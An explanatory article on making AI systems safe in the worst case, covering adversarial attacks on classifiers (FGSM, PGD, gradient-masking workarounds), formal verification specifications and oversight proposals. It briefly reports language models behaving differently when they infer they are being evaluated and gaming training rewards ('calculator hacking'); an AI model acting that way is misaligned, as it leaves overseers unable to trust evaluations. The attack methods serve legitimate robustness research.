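# Making AI systems safe in the worst case: adversarial testing, formal verification and informed oversight

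## Why good average performance is not enough

Worst-case safety research tries to ensure that an AI system never behaves in certain unacceptable ways, whatever input it receives. Machine-learning developers usually measure *average-case performance* instead, which is how well a system does on typical inputs. *Worst-case performance* is how badly it does on the most damaging input allowed. Three lines of research address the worst case. Adversarial machine learning searches for inputs that make a system fail and trains the system on them. Formal verification proves that no such inputs exist within stated bounds. Informed oversight gives the person or model judging a system access to the system's information and computations.

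### What a learned system is

A learned system is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by a training procedure rather than by programmers. Most current systems are neural networks, which compute their output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −3 and an added constant of 1, inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.4, so it outputs 1.4. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.9 give −1.5, so it outputs 0. Anyone who has the weights can redo this arithmetic, but there is too much of it to inspect, since even the networks of 2019 could have hundreds of millions of weights.

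Training uses a *loss*, a number that is large when the output is bad. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of examples, then repeats with another batch. An attacker can calculate the gradient with respect to the input instead, and use it to work out which small change to the input will do the most harm.

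Work in this field often deals with two kinds of system, classifiers and language models. A classifier computes a score for each possible label and picks the highest, or flags an input when one score passes a threshold. A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the software picks at random according to those probabilities, the same request can produce a thousand harmless replies and then a harmful one.

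Training lowers an estimate of E[L(x)], the expected loss over inputs x drawn from some distribution. The worst-case loss is max L(x) over every x in an allowed set. If losses range from 0 to 1, an input that appears once in ten million draws can add at most 0.0000001 to the expected loss, but it can raise the worst-case loss to 1 by itself.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that adding a heavy penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the loss still gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds once the inputs in use differ from those in training. The penalty can only act on failures that occur during training.

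### Good averages with failures underneath

Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind tested agents (systems trained to choose actions) that had to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes. The agents matched human performance on average. But when the researchers constructed mazes to make the agents fail, they found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*). Random sampling almost never produced such mazes. The agents still failed when the researchers removed many of the walls, so excessive difficulty does not explain the failures.

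A second case comes from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to block story continuations where a character is physically harmed. On 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, the classifier missed 2. Contractors whom the team asked to defeat it needed on average 20 minutes to write an injurious snippet that got through, or 13 minutes with a tool that suggested word changes. This comparison somewhat overstates the contractors' success, because their snippets counted as getting through if the classifier scored them below 5%, whereas the test used a far stricter cut-off of about 0.2%. After the team retrained the classifier on the collected attacks, the contractors' times at least doubled, to 44 and 26 minutes, but the number of misses on the ordinary test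 stayed at 2, so that test did not detect the improvement.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average-case ability even as systems improve. It cites the example of superhuman game-playing systems of the AlphaZero type, which had turned out to be highly vulnerable to deliberate attack.

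### What a clean test shows

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, the largest plausible p is, by convention, the one that would have given a clean result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and said it was valid for n above 30.

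A system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to estimate it well. A system that fails 100 times in a million uses would pass all 3,000 about 74% of the time. Lowering the upper bound to one failure in a million uses takes three million tests without a failure, and somebody has to judge each output correctly.

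Failures too rare to show up in testing still matter when a model is used on a large scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day.

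The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, a condition that O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists alongside the formula. For an AI system, this means that the inputs in deployment must resemble those in the test. If users ask different questions, the world changes, or someone searches for weaknesses, p in deployment differs from p in testing and the 3/n bound does not apply to it. Language models add a complication that surgery lacks, because they sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and then behave differently, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

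Their remedy is to make the test resemble actual use as closely as possible. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count misbehaviour. Over 60 pairs of behaviour and model release, predicted rates closely tracked the rates seen after release (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They trace most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. For unknown kinds of misbehaviour, they set their detection threshold at about 0.003%, which is still 30 cases in a million.

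Other researchers try to estimate rates of bad behaviour too low to measure by direct counting. A single reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, so Jones and colleagues measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a fresh reply to it would show the behaviour, which can be small without being zero. They fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale and extend it to larger numbers of queries. From 900 queries they forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and with only ten points, chance variation in the sample can shift the line.

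In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a chain of less rare ones. They sample prompts, keep those that produce the most severe responses, generate variants of them, raise the severity threshold and repeat. If a tenth of the samples pass each of four successive thresholds, the estimated probability of passing the last is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and the tester doesn't have to wait for such a rare event to occur by chance. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. They contrast this with red teaming, in which people or programs search for failures directly but can't estimate how probable those failures are, because the search changes the distribution. Their own estimates are for prompts built from random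 numbers, and they warn readers not to treat them as rates in actual use.

A more radical proposal is to stop relying on samples of the model's behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on estimating the probability of catastrophic failure from a network's weights, without having to observe a failure. The guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, low loss on 100 random inputs is not enough to conclude that average loss is low. ARC has an algorithm that outperforms sampling on average across simple networks with random weights, but trained networks, whose weights are not random, remain an open problem.

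All of these methods return a probability under some distribution of inputs, which is enough for many purposes. Ziegler and colleagues distinguish *low-stakes* settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from *high-stakes* settings, where the aim is to avoid even one catastrophic failure. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with a related division of the alignment problem into two parts, judging a system's actions well enough to train it and avoiding catastrophes.

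### Two programmes for the worst case

Christiano had taken up the second part in a February 2018 essay on techniques for optimising worst-case performance. He narrows the target to *malign* failures, in which the system stays competent but applies its abilities to an unintended goal. In a *benign* failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs poorly; its behaviour may be erratic, or may serve an outside attacker, as a security hole does. He thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible, although they can be disastrous when the stakes are high. He considers malign failures less likely and perhaps avoidable altogether.

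He concedes that the line between the two kinds of failure can blur. A system might predict what a person wants and then search all possible strategies for the one that best fits the prediction. A slight error in the prediction is only incompetence, but the search will exploit it and arrive at something the person would hate. He hopes that training systems to remain open to human correction, instead of pursuing a fixed guess at what humans want, would keep the two kinds of failure further apart, but he calls this highly speculative.

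The essay then proposes three techniques:

- *Adversarial training*: an adversary searches for inputs that cause catastrophe, and developers train the system on whatever it finds. The trouble is the failures it does not find. Christiano supposes that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to discover; the twentieth would then take 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years, while the world, far richer than any training procedure, may produce it much sooner.
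- *Verification*: a proof that no input leads to bad behaviour. Networks are large enough to make such proofs very hard, and someone must first write down what "bad" means.
- *Transparency*: examining the network's internal computation to predict when it would fail. Christiano is more hopeful here about malign failures than about benign ones. Training makes a part of a network competent only if that part does something on the training data, so competent misbehaviour should depend on machinery that investigators can watch at work during training.

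He expects all three techniques to work much better with an overseer significantly more capable than the system under training, because the overseer has to recognise catastrophic outputs. He hopes to obtain such an overseer through *amplification*, a family of methods that combine many calls to a weaker model into a stronger judge. Much of his optimism depends on this assumption. One commenter on the essay doubted that the techniques would provide a guarantee even with such an overseer, because an adversary might help a great deal without anyone being able to show that it had found every failure, and transparency tools might leave some failure modes invisible or incomprehensible.

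DeepMind's programme, which Kohli and colleagues set out a year later, applies software engineering's definition of a bug to learned systems. A bug is any behaviour inconsistent with the *specification*, the statement of what a system should do. A specification might require that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, that an agent never break a safety constraint, or that predictions obey the laws of physics. Adversarial testing searches for violations, robust training produces networks that both fit the data and satisfy the specification, and formal verification proves that no violation exists. The team acknowledge that search can miss violations. Many image classifiers that looked robust against weak attacks scored essentially 0% against stronger ones.

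The two programmes both use search and proof, but they target different failures. DeepMind gives the adversarial example of an image classifier that labels a sloth a race car after each pixel changes by at most 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepMind considers this a bug, but it is benign by Christiano's definitions because the classifier is wrong without pursuing a goal. The outcomes that worry Christiano most, such as a system working competently toward the wrong goal, are very hard to specify as a relationship between inputs and outputs. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely, and they list learning specifications from human feedback among the tasks ahead.

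Search, proof and oversight therefore depend on one another. Search can find a failure but cannot show that none remain. Proof can rule out every failure in a stated set, but only if someone has supplied a formula for failure. Where no formula exists, an overseer has to recognise the bad output, and search depends on that judgement too. In the Redwood experiment, human labellers decided whether each snippet described an injury, and Ziegler and colleagues assumed an oversight process that could detect a catastrophe in any new example, though it might be too expensive to run on every output in deployment. The failures an adversary finds also give the overseer specific cases to examine, and a view of the system's internals can direct the adversary to inputs it would not have tried. Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification. A proof could then carry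 that model's judgement over to a faster system, along with its errors.

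## Stating what must never happen

A specification for a neural network usually consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Let X be the set of inputs that meet the first condition and Y the set of acceptable outputs. The network f satisfies the specification if f(x) is in Y for every x in X. An x in X with f(x) outside Y is a *counterexample*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call the two conditions the pre-condition and the post-condition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on an annual contest in which every problem consists of these two conditions, a network and a time limit.

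The choice of X depends on the *threat model*, an assumption about which inputs or changes an adversary can use and what they know. The adversary's knowledge affects how a tester searches for failures, because an attacker who has the weights can compute gradients and one who sees only outputs cannot. A proof covers every x in X, so it holds whatever the adversary knows.

The required output, Y, is often the harder part of a specification to write. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that should recognise dogs. A formula for which pictures show a dog would be extremely hard to write, and anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Bollig contrasts this with properties such as robustness, which requires that small changes to an image do not change its label, and fairness, which requires that a decision about credit or a job does not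 depend on sensitive features. These are easier to write down because they compare the network's outputs with one another rather than with the correct answer.

### Local robustness

The most common specification of this kind is *local robustness* at a chosen input x:

for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, then label(x′) = label(x).

The maximum-change norm, ‖x′ − x‖∞, is the largest absolute difference between x′ and x in any single coordinate. If x is (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) and x′ is (0.53, 0.20, 0.88), the differences are 0.03, 0 and 0.02, so the norm is 0.03. Because only the largest difference counts, an adversary may change every coordinate by the full ε at once. X is therefore a box centred on x with sides of length 2ε.

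Even a small box holds too many inputs to test one by one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. One benchmark in the 2026 contest uses images of this size with ε = 1/255, which lets each number move one step up or down on the usual 256-step scale. This allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different digital images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

The formula avoids Bollig's difficulty by taking the label at x as given and requiring the same label nearby. A network that mislabels x can therefore satisfy the formula by giving the same wrong label throughout the box. The formula also depends on the correct label being the same everywhere in the box. If x is so close to the boundary between two classes that the box crosses it, a perfect classifier would violate the formula.

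### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal turns. Its developers stored the advisories in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. Engineers then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with a verification program of the same name.

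Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle θ to the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, the intruder's heading ψ relative to that heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories: Clear-of-Conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

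Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had never failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about two in a million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

Property 3 says in words that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, Clear-of-Conflict will not have the lowest score. In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input condition is:

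1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

*SpecRepair* (2021) gives the output condition as y₁ > min(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅), where y₁ is the score for Clear-of-Conflict.

The formal statement of Property 3 covers much less than its description in words. At these speeds the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would close the horizontal gap in under a second. Property 3 does not apply to a head-on intruder two miles away. The condition on ψ is also one-sided. Angles run from −π to π, so an intruder with ψ = −3.12 is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, but a proof of Property 3 does not cover it.

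A specification also has to say which networks it applies to. Katz and colleagues proved Property 3 for 42 networks but left out the three with a previous advisory of Clear-of-Conflict and τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) found violations on two of those three. Clear-of-Conflict may be reasonable there, since the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another minute, but someone told only that "Property 3 holds" would wrongly assume it holds on all 45 networks. The 2026 contest checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems.

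A counterexample can mean that the property is wrong, not the network. Under Property 2, Clear-of-Conflict must never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They attribute these to the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, and report that the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property had been too strict. Under Property 8, when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", one network must either repeat that advisory or choose Clear-of-Conflict. Here the counterexample exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. The program's answer had the same form in both cases, so people had to decide whether to change the network or the property.

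The team also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points on one network. At three of them, they proved that no input within a radius of 0.1 changed the advisory. At another, they found an input within 0.05 that changed it, but proved that none within 0.025 did. They conclude that engineers will have to set the acceptable radius separately for each point.

*Global robustness* requires that for any two inputs within ε of each other, every output score differs by no more than a set margin, so it does not depend on chosen points. To check it, Katz and colleagues ran two copies of the network side by side, which doubled the number of units, and they had to consider all inputs instead of only those in a small box. They managed this only for small networks.

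### Specifications for sentences

In image recognition, researchers can treat every point in the box as a valid image. Sentences don't vary continuously, so "within ε of this question" has no obvious meaning. Yet designers may need guarantees about sentences too. European Union legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks, and users can phrase that question in endlessly many ways.

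The safeNLP benchmark, part of the 2026 contest, turns this requirement into boxes as follows:

1. Take a sentence that asks the question, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate variants that keep its meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence.
3. Convert each variant into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed by another model so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The benchmark uses 30 numbers.
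4. Draw the smallest box that contains all the variants, by taking the lowest and highest value of each number.
5. Require a small classifier to recognise every point in the box as the question.

The contest uses 1,080 such boxes, drawn from two collections, one of questions about whether the speaker is a robot and one of medical queries. The proofs apply to the classifier that recognises the question. The specification doesn't cover the chatbot's reply or the model that computes the embeddings.

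Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, who developed the method behind the benchmark, call the mismatch between boxes and meanings the *embedding gap* in *NLP Verification* (2024). Only a tiny fraction of the points in a typical box correspond to real sentences, so a proof can cover infinitely many points but almost nothing a user would type. For boxes of fixed radius ε, they found that smaller boxes were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences with the same meaning. Boxes built around paraphrases did better on both counts.

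A box can also contain a sentence with a different meaning. The team asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. Vicuna produced a question about whether someone enjoys conversation. If that question's embedding falls inside the box, a proof guarantees that it gets the wrong label. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend publishing, alongside the share of boxes verified, how well the boxes capture new paraphrases and how often they include sentences that don't belong.

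### Writing the specification down for a program

Verification programs in the contest read specifications from files in a shared format, VNN-LIB. Each file describes a possible counterexample. For Property 3, it would contain the five input conditions and the requirement that the Clear-of-Conflict score be no higher than any of the other four. If the program proves that no input satisfies all of these, the property holds.

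Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, each of them a single array of numbers. Users worked around this by changing the network. The designers of one contest benchmark, a controller for taxiing aircraft, wanted to compare the output with a formula that depended on the input, so they added connections that copied the input values into the output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object to a related habit of merging several networks into one file before verification, because the merged network is not the one that will run in use. Their new version can express:

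- *Several networks, or several copies of one network.* Two copies are enough to state global robustness, or monotonicity, which means that a larger input never gives a smaller output. A user can also compare a network with its retrained version.
- *Several inputs and outputs*, for example an image and its metadata going in, and a label and an object's position coming out.
- *Values inside the network*, so that a condition can refer to a hidden layer.
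- *Number types.* Networks run on rounded, finite-precision numbers, but many verifiers reason as if the arithmetic were exact. A user must now declare a query "real" to permit this, and thereby accepts that the result may be unsound.

Version 2.0 also has a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning for every query. Version 1.0 had neither, and programs accepted slightly different dialects of it. In 2026, all benchmarks in the contest's main track had a 2.0 version, though some programs still fell back on 1.0 when they couldn't handle a construct.

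### When no formula is available

The new format still works with arithmetic conditions on numbers, and nobody knows how to express "harmful advice" that way. A learned checker can replace the missing formula. In one benchmark from Ladner and colleagues' report, one network generates images of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The specification requires the estimate to stay close to the request. Even with a valid proof of this, the image can be wrong if the second network's estimate is wrong.

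In a 2018 essay that takes this idea further, Christiano writes that the lack of a specification at first looks more like a deal-breaker than the size of the networks does. He offers three ways around it, but none satisfies him on its own.

The first is the slow model of the overseer. Developers would need it only during verification, so it could be far too slow for everyday use. The ACAS Xu lookup table served a similar purpose by confirming that the counterexample to Property 8 was a real error, though the table was already complete and did not model human judgement.

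The second uses amplification to obtain that model. A trusted model of the process that amplification starts from, such as a person answering short questions, gives a trusted model of the overseer. Developers could verify a fast model against this overseer model, use the fast model to build a stronger overseer, and repeat. They would still need a trusted model for the first round. Christiano suggests restricting that round to a narrow range of questions, using weaker models, or replacing the person with a simple, explicit core of reasoning.

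His third proposal is verification without a specification. The most direct way to prove that no input causes a failure is to check every input, but there are far too many. Proof methods reduce the number of checks by giving the adversary more freedom than a real attacker has. For example, suppose a network computes x − x for x between 0 and 1, and failure means an output above 2. An imaginary adversary who may choose the two x's separately can get an output of at most 1, so no real input can cause a failure. Christiano proposes extending a catastrophe-checker to cover such imaginary attacks and then searching for attacks that it flags. He expects the result to have a subtle statistical meaning rather than to be a traditional proof. Similarly, ARC currently plans to make its estimator of catastrophic failure robust to adversaries and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

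Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the specification problem seemed to rule out verification unless it was combined with other methods, because people cannot write down a good specification of what they want. He accepted that verification could in theory carry guarantees from one model to another, as Christiano proposed, but expected this to be very expensive. Most verification techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification, but consulting an overseer is slow and expensive. Verification would also require extending the overseer's judgements to every possible input, using only limited access to the overseer.

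Christiano answered that the compute needed for verification depends on how much the specification takes to run relative to the model. If the overseer model takes somewhat more compute than the model under test, verification should become only somewhat more demanding. Shah conceded that he had probably been imagining a very fast model. He still expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training, and the ratio to grow in more complex environments. Christiano doubted that this holds in general. He argued that verification might add little compute if the task takes up nearly all of the model's capacity and the property is easy to satisfy, so that some model close to any given one has it. Shah agreed that his argument did not always apply and so was not a clear obstruction.

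The exchange weakened the objection about computation but did not settle it. A program like Reluplex has to reason about the whole specification together with the network, rather than query the specification one input at a time. A learned overseer would add all its units to the problem, and Katz and colleagues could handle a second copy of a network only when the network was small. Shah's other objection remains largely unanswered, because all three proposals need a model or checker whose judgement people already trust.

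### Inputs the specification leaves out

A system can provably meet a precise specification that omits inputs that matter. Local robustness covers only small changes to each input value, up to a limit ε that is typically 8/255, or about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an image rotates slightly, a pixel at the edge of a dark object may go from black to white, a change of 1, so the specification doesn't cover the rotated image. Raising ε to 1 would cover it, but would also cover every other possible image, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label.

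Researchers have therefore written specifications for particular kinds of change. The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 contest covers camera movement. Its designers project images from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room and record the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. Another benchmark uses a generative network trained to slant handwritten digits, and requires the classifier to correctly classify every image the generator produces within a set range. Fog and snow would each need their own generator, and a proof would cover only the conditions that generator can produce.

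In the contest's traffic-sign benchmark, one network recognised 96% of German signs in ordinary tests, but 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the Belgian and Chinese test signs were all of types that also occur in the German collection. All the specifications for this network are boxes around three German images, so proving every one of them would provide no assurance about Chinese signs.

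*Unrestricted adversarial examples* are failing inputs that need not resemble any ordinary input. The contractors in the Redwood experiment could produce these because they could write any snippet they liked. A wholly new story would have fallen outside the boxes around the snippets in the test set. It also has no neighbour whose label it can take, so a person or a trusted model has to judge whether the classifier got it wrong.

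## Searching for inputs that make a system fail

Searching for failures means looking for a counterexample to a specification. When the specification is local robustness, the counterexample is an *adversarial example*, an input that the system mislabels even though it is so close to an ordinary input that it should get the same label.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make a network assign l to x + r. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss treats l as the desired output, and c sets how much weight the size of the change gets relative to the loss. They found a suitable change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of examples,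 the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich, although the pixels had changed by only about 0.7% of their range on average.

Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of the images correctly after the team added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large left none classified correctly.

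Adversarial examples also *transfer*: an input made to fool one network often fools another. In one of the team's tests, a digit classifier misclassified 20.3% of the examples made to fool a larger one, but made no errors on images with bigger, random changes.

### Why small changes are enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An adversary who may change each input by up to ε raises the output most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative one. If there are n weights of average magnitude a, the output rises by ε × a × n. The total effect therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each input stays the same.

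A linear model for 32-by-32 colour images has 3,072 inputs. If its weights have size 0.01 and each input can change by up to ε = 8/255, the worst change shifts the output by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. If the correct label is ahead by 0.5, the worst change overturns it, but random noise of the same size would practically never do so.

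Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough. Designers choose units such as the ReLU partly because they behave almost linearly, which makes networks easier to train. An attacker can therefore treat the network as linear near x and use the gradient in place of the weights. This gives the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

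Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so the attack uses the direction of each slope and ignores its steepness.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits after this change because the original images are almost purely black and white. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, a step with ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. The method is exact for linear classifiers. When applied to one that distinguished 3s and 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

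### An attack worked by hand

The following network has two inputs and is small enough to attack with pencil and paper:

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4.

It fails when m is below 0. At (1, 1), m is 2 − 0 − 0.4 = 1.6. Suppose an adversary may change each input by up to ε = 0.9, so each can range from 0.1 to 1.9.

Raising either input by a small amount raises the first ReLU by the same amount. The second ReLU is exactly at 0, where its slope is undefined but software commonly treats it as 0. With that choice, the gradient of m is (1, 1). The adversary wants to lower m, so they subtract 0.9 from both inputs. This single step reaches (0.1, 0.1), where m is 0.2 − 0 − 0.4 = −0.2, which is a failure.

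About 6% of the points in the box fail, most of them in a thin strip where x₂ is below 0.2. Twenty random tests would find no failures about 31% of the time, even though this box has only two dimensions.

An attacker who sees only the outputs can estimate the gradient. They evaluate m at (1.1, 1) and (0.9, 1), which gives 1.6 and 1.5, and divide the difference by 0.2 to get a slope of 0.5 for x₁. The same calculation for x₂ gives 1.5. Both slopes are positive, as before, so the attack takes the same step to (0.1, 0.1). Each step takes two evaluations per input value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image.

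### Many small steps

In larger networks the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the far side of the box. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

1. Start at x, or at a random point in the box around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
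4. Bring back any coordinate that has left the box or the range of valid inputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then restart from another random point.

If any run finds a failure, the input counts as broken. In the example network, a run with α = 0.3 might start at (1.5, 0.5), where m is 0.6. Only x₂ affects m there, so the attack lowers x₂ to 0.2, where m is 0. Another step would take x₂ to −0.1, outside the box, so the attack sets it to 0.1, and m falls to −0.2.

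The result of an attack depends on the attacker's choices. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that repeating an attack can often lower a defence's measured accuracy by 10% or more. Adding iterations is a less reliable way to strengthen an attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a thousand-step attack may be hardly stronger than a short one. Their attack, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. It begins with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole box of allowed perturbations. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the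 best point found so far.

In Croce and Hein's tests, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. When p is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels but can cause this. On one published CIFAR-10 classifier, they found that almost every number in the gradient was zero, and that dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

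They propose an alternative to the cross-entropy loss. It takes the gap between the correct label's score and the highest wrong score, and divides it by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. Under the best fixed-step attack with cross-entropy, 43 defended models still classified an average of 54.84% of images correctly. Auto-PGD lowered this average only to 54.00% with cross-entropy, but to 48.53% with the new loss.

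Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the weights. A *score-based* attack uses only the output scores, and a *decision-based* attack uses only the final label. In a *transfer* attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples for a substitute network and tries them on the target. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so surviving one is weak evidence of robustness. Decision-based attacks can do as well as gradient attacks if they run long enough.

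### Defences that only hide their failures

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a system still handles correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. It is an upper estimate, since a better attack can lower it. A developer can therefore get a high figure by making the system more robust or by making the attack work badly.

The second can easily happen in the example network. If a developer adds a step that rounds both inputs to one decimal place, tiny changes to the inputs no longer affect the output. The gradient is then 0 almost everywhere, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves from its starting point. A tester who ran either one from (1, 1) would conclude that the network is safe. But (0.1, 0.1) still gives −0.2, and about 3% of the points in the box still fail.

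Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and a way round each:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attacker runs the network normally but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the troublesome step. In the example, treating the rounding as if it returned its input unchanged restores the gradient (1, 1). The team call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
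- *Stochastic gradients* come from defences that change the input or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a defence processes the input through a long loop before classifying it. The attacker searches only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, and can then ignore the loop.

They also list signs that an attack is failing for some reason other than the system's robustness. One gradient step may work better than many, or an attack without gradients may beat one that uses them. Random sampling may find failures that gradient attacks miss, as in the rounded network. An attack may fail to reach 100% success even when it can change the input without limit, or a larger ε may not raise its success rate.

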